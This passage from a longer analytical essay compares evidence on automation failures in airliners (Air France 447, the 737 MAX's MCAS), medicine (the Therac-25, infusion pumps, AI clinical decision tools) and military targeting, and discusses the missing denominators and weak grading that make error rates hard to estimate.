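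The label "pilot error" can also hide a design that makes the error likely. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The autopilot could follow either a descent angle or a descent speed, and the crew set both with the same knob. Investigators thought it likely that the pilots meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in speed mode, where the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as they intended. The display showed "33" for the speed and "3.3" for the angle. In Reason's terms this was probably a slip, and any pilot might have made it. Airbus later changed the display to show the speed in four digits.

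Accident statistics also leave out the times when people prevent a crash. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down over the Indian Ocean, throwing passengers against the ceiling and injuring more than 100 people. The pilots regained control and landed at a remote airfield in Western Australia. Nobody died and the airline repaired the aircraft, so counts of fatal accidents or destroyed planes don't include the flight.

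A working group of the FAA and the aviation industry reported in 2013 that crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of the ordinary flights that observers had monitored from the cockpit. Researchers at NASA compared this rate with the record for 2007–2016, when jets made 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If the 20% rate held throughout that period, crews managed malfunctions on nearly 49 million flights. If human error caused 80% of the accidents, it caused about 310, or one for every 157,000 flights with a malfunction.

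That ratio overstates the pilots' contribution to safety, because most malfunctions are minor and many would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. Nobody knows how many of the 49 million flights would have crashed without a pilot on board. But a fair estimate of how many crashes automation would prevent has to subtract those crashes, and the 80% figure does not account for them.

### Air France 447

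On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. A few hours later, it was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with two copilots in charge while the captain rested. In 2012, France's accident investigators, the BEA, published a report that describes what happened almost second by second.

Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three sets, but all were of the same design and were exposed to the same ice. The computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed and could not determine which were correct, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. Just as the pilots took over, the flight controls also switched to a simpler mode without stall protection, the safeguard that contributes so much to generation 4's safety record.

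The plane was flying normally at that moment. The pilots would probably have been fine if they had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly the same. But one of them pulled back on the stick, and the plane climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning sounded. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the plane was entering a stall, and the pilot kept pulling the nose up.

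The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the wing's angle readings as invalid and silenced the alarm, although the plane was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose enough to restart the alarm. The captain returned to the cockpit but could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

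The pilots of Air France 447 made a mistake in Reason's sense, because they acted on a wrong idea of what the plane was doing. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which Airbus planes of the same family lost reliable speed readings while cruising, as Flight 447 did, and the crew kept control in all of them. We can't calculate a success rate from these cases, since the BEA chose ones with good records and crews probably never reported others. But they show that ordinary pilots could handle the fault and that airlines could have seen the problem coming. The crew of Flight 447 had never practiced flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

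The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this predicament 26 years earlier in her paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which was mainly about factories and power plants. She observed that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

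People are bad at both monitoring automation and taking over from it, and the automation makes both problems worse. They can't stay alert for long while watching a display on which almost nothing happens, and their skills fade because they only watch. Automation also tends to hand over control in unusual situations, which require more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge added that a good automatic system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

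Air France 447 fits her account closely, but a single accident chosen because it fits is weak evidence. The overall record is more favorable to automation. Airliners routinely hand control back to their pilots, yet generation 4 aircraft have the lowest accident rate of any generation. Automation can make its operators worse at handling emergencies and still save lives if it prevents more emergencies than they mishandle.

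### The 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX crashes, a sensor failed and the automation acted on the false reading instead of disengaging. The pilots had to counteract its commands.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX as a more efficient version of a jet it had sold since the 1960s. Its engines were bigger and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane handle like the older 737, so that pilots would need little retraining. When the wing's angle to the air was too steep, MCAS swiveled the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

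In the first design, MCAS acted only if the plane was also undergoing unusually strong acceleration, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing then extended it to lower speeds, removed the acceleration condition and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. It could also act again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it, any number of times. The plane had two sensors for the wing's angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

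On paper, that did not breach the rule against single failures, because the rule applies only to failures that would be catastrophic. Boeing had in effect treated the pilots as the backup system. It judged that they would recognize an unwanted movement of the tail within seconds and switch off the motor that drives it, so it classified a false activation in ordinary flight as "major", a milder category. A single failure is allowed to cause a major condition, and the numerical target is 10,000 times less strict than for a catastrophic one.

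The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the tail's movement, but not to the shaking control column, warning sounds and conflicting pilots' displays that came with it when a sensor actually failed. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The pilots did work as a backup once, on 28 October 2018, when a Lion Air MAX took off from Bali with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the tail motor. They flew on to Jakarta and landed.

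The next morning, a different crew flew the same plane out of Jakarta with the fault unrepaired. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not cut power to the trim motor. He then handed control to the first officer, who made weaker corrections, and the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the tail motor, and the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. This crew did switch off the motor, but the tail was already pushing the nose down, and the plane was going so fast that they couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down one last time. The crash killed 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was at fault, but objected that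 the investigators had written too little about the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff power.

Boeing's statistical summary classifies the Ethiopian crash as a system or component failure and the Lion Air crash as loss of control in flight. Anyone who used those categories to separate machine failures from other accidents would put two crashes involving the same software fault in different groups.

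Some of the conduct that led to the crashes appears to have been a violation rather than an error. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the expansion of MCAS. A jury later acquitted the one pilot who was tried.

### The MAX's accident rate

Boeing's current summary does not give the number of flights that the MAX had made when regulators grounded it in March 2019. Outside estimates run from about 500,000 to 650,000. The rate is then between

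2 / 0.65 million = 3.1 and 2 / 0.5 million = 4.0 fatal accidents per million flights.

| | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2017 to grounding | 3.1 to 4.0 |
| 737 MAX, 2017 to 2025 | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320neo, its main rival, to 2025 | 0.04 |
| All generation 3 jets, 2016–2025 | 0.14 |
| Generation 1 jets, ten years to the early 1980s | 2.45 |

(The second and third rows count only accidents that also destroyed the aircraft, which makes no difference to the MAX.)

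A new jet from a manufacturer with 60 years' experience had a worse record at first than the jets of the 1950s had by the end of their service. With only two crashes, the true rate is uncertain, but bad luck is a poor explanation. At the generation 3 rate, the chance of two or more fatal accidents in that many flights is between about one in 250 and one in 430. Investigators also traced both crashes to the same fault.

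The average of 0.27 obscures the MAX's disastrous first two years, because the aircraft has had no fatal accident since it returned to service and each safe flight lowers the average. Airbus classes the MAX as generation 3, so the worst recent failure of flight-control software counts against the older generation rather than against fly-by-wire aircraft.

The rate was much less informative after the first crash, when there was only one accident to go on, and the FAA did not rely on it. FAA engineers estimated in late 2018 that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software because it believed the reminder to pilots would keep the risk low enough until then. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first.

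### Limiting what the software could do

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the wing's angle becomes too steep. It can't move the tail farther than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

The first change makes a false activation less likely, and the other two limit the damage if one happens. Engineers call limiting the damage this way reducing the software's authority, which in aviation includes how far a system can move a control. The changes made MCAS safer without giving it a better model of flight, and much the same was true of Railway's repair after the PocketOS deletion.

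The FAA also required simulator training on MCAS, so Boeing lost the saving that had shaped the design. Congress told the agency to make manufacturers document how quickly they expect pilots to respond to a failure, and the FAA's 2024 guidance emphasizes this requirement. A manufacturer may still count on a pilot as a safeguard, but it has to show that the pilot can fill that role.

### The A320 recall

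On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. At least 15 people needed hospital treatment, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus traced the event to a computer that controls surfaces on the wings and tail, and concluded that intense radiation from the sun could corrupt its data. Solar activity that day had been unremarkable, so some radiation researchers doubted that the sun was responsible and suggested a cosmic ray from deeper in space.

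On 28 November, Airbus announced that about 6,000 A320-family planes, more than half of those in service, needed a repair before they carried passengers again. EASA made the repair compulsory. For most of the planes, this meant reverting to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. By 1 December, fewer than 100 planes still needed the repair.

The shared program put thousands of aircraft at risk at once, but the same change could fix most of them. The recall shows that an industry can move much faster when it treats an injury as a warning, since Airbus acted within a month even though nobody had died.

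### Why the record does not carry over to AI agents

Most of what makes airliners safe to automate is missing from AI agents. MCAS only moved one surface under stated conditions. Boeing misjudged how bad a false activation would be, but its engineers could at least list it as a possible failure and argue about it. The one-in-a-billion target depends on such lists, as the assumption of 100 possible catastrophic failures on Concorde shows. Nobody could write such a list, or an error table like those used in nuclear plants, for a general agent like the one at PocketOS.

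Aircraft software also stays the same for long periods, and manufacturers must reassess its safety when they change it. Generation 4 jets have made more than 293 million flights since 1988, many of them with systems that changed little from year to year. AI companies replace their models too often to build a comparable record. The A320 recall suggests that an old record may be poor evidence of safety after a change, since the fix for most of the planes was to remove the newer version.

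When an airliner crashes, an international treaty obliges the state where it happened to investigate. But IATA found that states had completed only 63% of reports on accidents in 2019–2023 as the treaty requires, and only 19% in Africa. No comparable treaty covers AI agents. METR could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave METR's investigators access.

An even larger gap is the lack of data on uneventful cases. Calculating the MAX's accident rate required the number of accidents and the number of flights, and the number of flights was harder to find. METR's list of AI agent incidents doesn't include the number of tasks that agents completed without incident, so the list alone isn't enough to calculate an incident rate.

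## Automation failures in medicine

Unlike airlines, which know how many fatal accidents they had last year, hospitals do not know how many of their patients died of medical error. Published estimates for the United States differ about tenfold. Any claim that a machine is safer than a doctor therefore depends on a disputed human error rate.

Deaths from medical error are hard to count partly because most patients who die after a mistake were already ill. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, imagine a man in intensive care with failing organs who gets a rash from an antibiotic that had given him an allergic reaction before. The rash is a preventable injury. If he dies of organ failure a week later, the antibiotic probably did not kill him, but a reviewer who counts deaths that follow errors might include him.

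### How many people medical error kills

The best-known estimate, 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year, comes from *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine. The institute did no new research. It scaled up two earlier reviews of hospital records, one from New York in 1984 and one from Utah and Colorado in 1992. The upper figure is roughly

33.6 million admissions × 3.7% with an injury caused by care × 13.6% of those fatal × 58% preventable ≈ 98,000.

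The last percentage is the least certain. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a 2000 review of the institute's evidence, found good support for the share of patients injured but less clear support for the claim that about half of the injuries were preventable. Lucian Leape, a chief investigator of the New York study, argued in 1993 that 78% of the deaths were preventable, which would be about 140,000 a year.

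In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) put the total number of deaths from medical error at 251,454 a year and called error the third leading cause of death in the United States. As Shojania and Dixon-Woods point out, this figure was the average of four earlier estimates, though newspapers reported it as a new study. Three of the estimates came from reviews that found 9, 12 and 14 deaths. The 14 were among 2,341 admissions to hospitals in North Carolina. The United States has about 36 million admissions a year, so each death in that sample stands for about 15,000 in the country, and chance could easily have made the count 8 or 20. The samples also left out healthy women giving birth, but the national admissions total includes them, and childbirth is the most common reason for going into hospital. The fourth estimate came from a company that sells hospital ratings, and would mean that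 more than half of all deaths in American hospitals are preventable.

*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight studies of deaths rather than admissions. Doctors had read the records of 12,503 patients who died in hospital and judged whether better care would probably have saved them. They judged that it would have for 3.1%, which comes to about 22,000 American deaths a year. At most about 7,000 of those patients would have lived more than three months with better care.

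This method is more direct, but it has problems too. None of the eight studies was American. When two doctors read the same record, they agreed only moderately, and there is no independent way to check who was right. Most importantly, reviewers counted a death only if they thought it was more than 50% likely to have been preventable. If 100 patients who died had each had a 20% chance of surviving with better care, error killed about 20 of them, but reviewers would count none of these deaths.

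Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, looked only at missed and delayed diagnoses, but in clinics and emergency departments as well as hospital wards. They took the number of people who get each dangerous disease and multiplied it by the share whom doctors miss and the share who suffer for it. For stroke:

952,000 strokes × 17.5% missed ≈ 166,000 missed strokes, of which about 94,000 end in death or permanent disability.

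Extrapolating from 15 diseases to the rest gave an estimate of 795,000 serious harms a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.

| | What it counts | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rodwin and colleagues | Hospital deaths that were probably preventable | 22,000 |
| Institute of Medicine | Deaths from preventable injuries in hospital | 44,000–98,000 |
| Makary and Daniel | Average of four estimates for hospitals | 251,000 |
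| Newman-Toker and colleagues | Deaths after a missed diagnosis, in any setting | 371,000 (plus 424,000 disabilities) |

The wider setting explains only part of the gap between the first and last rows. Newman-Toker and colleagues attribute about 105,000 of their deaths to misdiagnosis in hospital, which is nearly five times Rodwin and colleagues' total for hospital errors of every kind. The rest of the gap comes from differences in method. If doctors miss a stroke and the patient dies, one estimate may count the death because missed strokes are deadlier on average, while the other may exclude it because nobody could say that this patient would have lived.

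The low figure seems more believable for clear-cut cases, where a competent colleague would conclude from the file that the error killed the patient. The higher figures may be more accurate for cases where the error reduced the patient's chance of survival, except Makary and Daniel's, which has too little evidence behind it. The choice of estimate matters for policy because a machine that halved fatal hospital errors would save about 11,000 lives a year on one estimate and 125,000 on another, and people might accept very different risks to get it.

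These totals are little use for judging a particular machine, which requires a rate per patient, but the evidence on rates is somewhat better. In a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, about 7% of patients had at least one preventable injury from their care, and 1% had one that was serious, life-threatening or fatal, according to the Lown Institute's *Despite patient safety efforts, adverse events in hospitals still common, study shows*. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the chance of serious harm from a missed diagnosis at less than 0.1% per visit to a doctor, but at about 4% for a patient who has a dangerous disease. A machine tested on very sick patients will therefore look much worse than the 0.1% figure, though it may still do better than doctors, whose rate for patients with dangerous diseases is about 4%.

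### The Therac-25 overdoses

The most famous machine failures in medicine involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Its software was far simpler than today's AI. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses at four clinics in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three patients died of their injuries.

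The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The danger was that the strong beam might fire with the turntable in the wrong position.

In March 1986, the operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within a few seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and did not detect changes made during that time. One part of the program set up the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading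 that was too low. The operator, who was used to the machine stopping for minor reasons, pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but the patient probably received between 16,500 and 25,000, and died five months later.

The operator had made a mistake and corrected it, as a careful person should. Only fast typing could trigger the fault, so it became more likely as operators gained practice.

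The earlier Therac-20 had related software faults, but they had hurt nobody. It had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that shut off the beam if the settings did not match. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the computer to do the same checks. The Therac-20's interlocks had also kept the faults hidden, because when a fault occurred, the operator saw only that the machine would not start.

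AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explanation. The company later told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, by which it meant hours of use. Under the 3/n rule, 2,700 hours without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once in 900 hours. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a small switch, replaced it, and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

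AECL had installed 11 Therac-25 machines, and more than a third of the clinics that had one had an overdose. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in the two years before its first accident, but Leveson and Turner give no total for treatments across all the clinics, so we can't say how often a treatment led to an overdose.

AECL finally added hardware safeguards to the Therac-25 in 1987. Like the later limits on the 737 MAX's software, these restricted what a fault could do, whether or not engineers had found it. Manufacturers have not entirely kept to this approach. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published 30 years later, Leveson writes that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

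### Counts without rates

Infusion pumps, which push drugs and fluids into a patient's veins at a set rate, are much more common than radiotherapy machines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of pump problems from 2005 to 2009. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) adds that more than 500 of the reports involved a death, and that software defects were among the most common problems. Some pumps registered one keystroke as two, so a nurse who entered 10 milliliters an hour got 100. Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times, and the FDA put 14 of those recalls in its most serious class, for faults with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death.

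There is no denominator at all. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA/AAMI call for safety in infusion pumps* (2012) makes the obvious point that the 56,000 reports may sound astounding until one considers all the pumps that worked. Nobody counts those. The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = uses × problems per use × share of problems that somebody reports

Two pump models can get the same number of problem reports even if one fails 20 times as often as the other. Suppose hospitals use the first model a million times a year, it has a problem once in 1,000 uses, and staff report a tenth of the problems. Suppose they use the second only 10,000 times a year, but it has a problem once in 50 uses and staff report half of the problems. Each model would get 100 reports a year.

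American manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that they think a device may have caused, while doctors and patients can choose whether to report. Even mandatory reports depend on someone suspecting the device, and a nurse who finds that a patient has received too much morphine may assume that a colleague typed the wrong number. The reports also do not establish that the device caused the harm, and several may describe the same event. They are still useful for finding faults, which does not require knowing how often devices fail. In its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the FDA concluded from them that many pump problems came from poor design and engineering.

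Failure rates are easier to estimate for surgical robots, because their main manufacturer publishes how many operations they perform. Alemzadeh and colleagues analyzed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Surgeons did more than 1.7 million robotic operations in that period. Deaths and injuries together averaged about 83 per 100,000 operations and stayed fairly steady over the years. But these figures depend on what gets reported. In 2012 the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, began to report more kinds of instrument trouble, which would have raised the number of recorded malfunctions even if the robots had worked as before.

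The deaths also can't be attributed to the robots without a comparison with ordinary surgery, in which some patients die too. The robots make no decisions, because a surgeon controls every movement from a console. The figures therefore reflect broken instruments, electrical faults and surgeons' errors, and are weak evidence about what would happen if software performed the surgery.

The clearest figures on devices that do contain AI come from recalls. Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 950 such devices, authorized by the FDA up to November 2024, with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices, or 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. The 6% is a share of devices and doesn't measure the risk to patients. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than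 90% of the recalls. They may build worse devices, or they may sell more of them and watch them more closely. A recall can also be for anything from a dangerous fault to a routine software update.

A Reuters investigation in February 2026 found a more worrying pattern in TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the three years or so before its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports, including some in which the system had allegedly misled surgeons about where in a patient's head they were operating. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The increase is large enough to justify investigating its cause, but without the number of operations before and after the change, nobody can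 tell from the reports how much of it came from the AI, greater use or publicity.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Researchers can avoid missing denominators by choosing the patients in advance and counting errors among all of them. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, did this at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. They report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579.

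Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda randomly gave about half of all the clinicians AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they worked. The tool showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning but could then ignore it.

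To judge the results, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Korom and colleagues report the relative reductions and how many visits it took to prevent one error, from which the approximate error rates follow:

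| | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The reductions are real improvements, but the reviewers judged that about half of the visits with AI help still had a treatment error.

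Those rates are uncertain. When two doctors reviewed the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different panel might well have found error rates of 30% or 70%. This matters less for the comparison between the groups, because reviewers who did not know who had the tool would tend to be equally harsh on both, and random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

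A more serious worry is that the reviewers saw only notes, not patients. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. For some of the errors the tool seemed to prevent, clinicians without it may have asked the right question but not written it down. This could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, though it is a less natural explanation for fewer wrong prescriptions.

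Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a much larger study might be needed to find an effect. Patients' behavior may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely than other patients to seek more care elsewhere.

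Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the other, with one death in each group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. The infant who died in the AI group had triggered several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen, but the clinician may never have seen them. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved nearly as often as clinicians who could not see them, and treatment errors hardly fell. Most of the benefit appeared only after Penda fixed the software's delays, coached staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Visits with AI Consult took longer, about 16 minutes compared with 13.

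OpenAI paid for the study, chose the panel of reviewers, took part in the analysis, and employs seven of the 18 authors. Random assignment and hidden group labels limit how much its involvement could have distorted the results, but an independent repetition would be very useful.

### Doctors and AI on the same cases

The Nairobi study compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who did not, so it did not test AI alone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) did test AI alone, and its 2026 revision is among the most careful comparisons of harmful advice.

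The researchers took 100 cases from messages in which doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for help. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic, 4,249 in all. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated how much each action would help or harm the patient. With these ratings, the researchers could count both errors of commission (recommending something harmful) and errors of omission (leaving out something the patient needed).

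Wu and colleagues scored 24 AI systems and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Tools that look up medical references before answering did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a plan of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst AI system therefore had less potential for severe harm than no care, a relevant comparison for patients who would wait months for a specialist.

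The doctors' part was a randomized trial in which 101 generalists each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Each plan got a combined score for including what the patient needed and avoiding what would harm them. Doctors scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than many of the AI systems did alone. They often left out good advice the chatbot had given them, and those who used it exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the chatbot.

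This is good evidence that leading AI systems write more complete plans than generalists do on questions that generalists find hard, but weaker evidence that the systems are safer. The automated grader counted an action as omitted unless the plan stated it, and a doctor may not write down "come back if it gets worse" because they would say it to any patient at the end of the visit. The generalists were also answering questions meant for specialists, and the specialists wrote the answer key.

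*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance when it scored six models separately for harm from what they said and harm from what they left out. Omissions did more harm in all six. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score for harmful advice, 0.09, but scored 1.13 for omissions, while Claude Opus scored 0.16 and 0.79. A model trained mainly to avoid saying anything dangerous can look very safe on a test that counts only harmful statements. Claude Opus was also the main grader, so its good result deserves some caution.

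Grading is a weak point of this research because no group of doctors can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so studies use language models as graders. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an earlier finding that when different language models give absolute scores, they agree with one another barely more than chance would predict. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by having their grader decide only whether a plan included each listed action. The grader agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

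### Wrong answer keys and patients on paper

All of these comparisons require a correct answer, which in medicine is often another doctor's opinion. Suppose an expert panel diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 50 of them wrong. If the panel's diagnoses are treated as correct, a machine that diagnosed everyone correctly would appear to make 50 errors, while one that copied the panel would appear to make none. *Framing diagnostic error* warns that a wrong diagnosis can stay hidden when several clinicians agree on it, and may come to light only later or after a complaint. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three raters did, which excludes one doctor's unusual opinion but not a mistake that all three were taught. The best remedy is to wait for a biopsy, a later scan or an autopsy to show what the patient had, but this is slow and leaves out patients who never come back.

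Written cases are also easier than patients because someone has already chosen the facts to include. Wu and colleagues used real questions and left them mostly unpolished, but they added missing details so that the cases made sense. A patient may forget to mention a drug, or may describe chest pain as indigestion. In three of Penda's 12 safety reports, AI advice could not have helped, because the clinician had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left too soon.

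In a randomized study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave language models written descriptions of ten medical situations, and the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. The researchers then asked 1,298 members of the British public to imagine themselves in those situations and consult the same models. Participants named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. Participants using the models left out important details and did not always recognize the right answer among several suggestions. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the 95% score did not measure how well people would do with the models' help.

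Written cases can put doctors at a disadvantage too, because doctors can't examine the patient, notice that she is gray and sweating, or ask her husband what happened. A trial with real patients is the only good way to find out whether written cases disadvantage doctors or AI more.

### Fewer errors and more harm

A fair trial with real patients can show an average improvement and still miss rare disasters. The AI group in the Nairobi study included about 20,600 visits, and nobody reported any harm caused by the tool's advice. By the 3/n rule, such harm could still occur in up to about one visit in 6,900, or 58 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. That limit assumes staff noticed and reported every case, which voluntary reporting can't guarantee. The tool would probably be worth having anyway, because it would prevent an estimated 29,000 treatment errors a year.

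A machine can even make fewer errors than doctors and do more harm. Wu and colleagues gave a moderate harm 8 times the weight of a mild one, and a severe harm 24 times. Apply those weights to 1,000 imaginary consultations:

| | Mild errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors | All errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 150 | 40 | 10 | 200 | 150 + 320 + 240 = 710 |
| Machine | 60 | 24 | 36 | 120 | 60 + 192 + 864 = 1,116 |

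The machine makes 40% fewer errors but causes 57% more harm, because it more often misses something fatal. It makes fewer trivial mistakes, perhaps because it never gets tired or forgets a routine test. A company could truthfully advertise the 40% reduction in errors without mentioning the increase in harm.

The weights are a judgement. Wu and colleagues chose theirs because they gave stable rankings, not because anyone had shown that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. But in this example, the machine does more harm whenever a severe error counts for more than about 8.4 mild ones, and almost anyone would set the weight above 8.4 if "severe" includes death and "mild" means a needless blood test.

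If a doctor checked the machine's plans and caught half of the severe errors, the machine's total would fall to 684, slightly below the doctors' 710. But if those errors are mostly omissions, as they were in the tests by Wu and colleagues, the doctor has to notice that a needed test is missing from the plan.

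## Errors that people and machines make together: military targeting

Researchers can test a doctor alone, an AI system alone, and the two together on the same patients, but they can rarely run such a test on decisions about what to bomb. An officer might approve a target that software recommended based on a record analysts made ten years earlier. If the target turns out to be a school, it may be impossible to say how much of the error came from people and how much from the software.

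Something like this seems to have happened in the southern Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Sources disagree about how many people died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a United Nations mission's figure of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites a higher toll from Iranian state media, 168 children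 and 14 adults. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died.

The first American reviews, finished within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. But the Pentagon had not published its full inquiry by 23 October, so most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists.

### From an old record to a missile

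The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and those from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance. In images from December 2025, people appear to be playing in the schoolyard. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, gives these details in a summary of CNN's reporting. The American military's records still labeled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

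At least one intelligence analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. CNN's sources also described a surveillance tool that had picked up the changes, but its findings did not reach the database. This may be the same episode.

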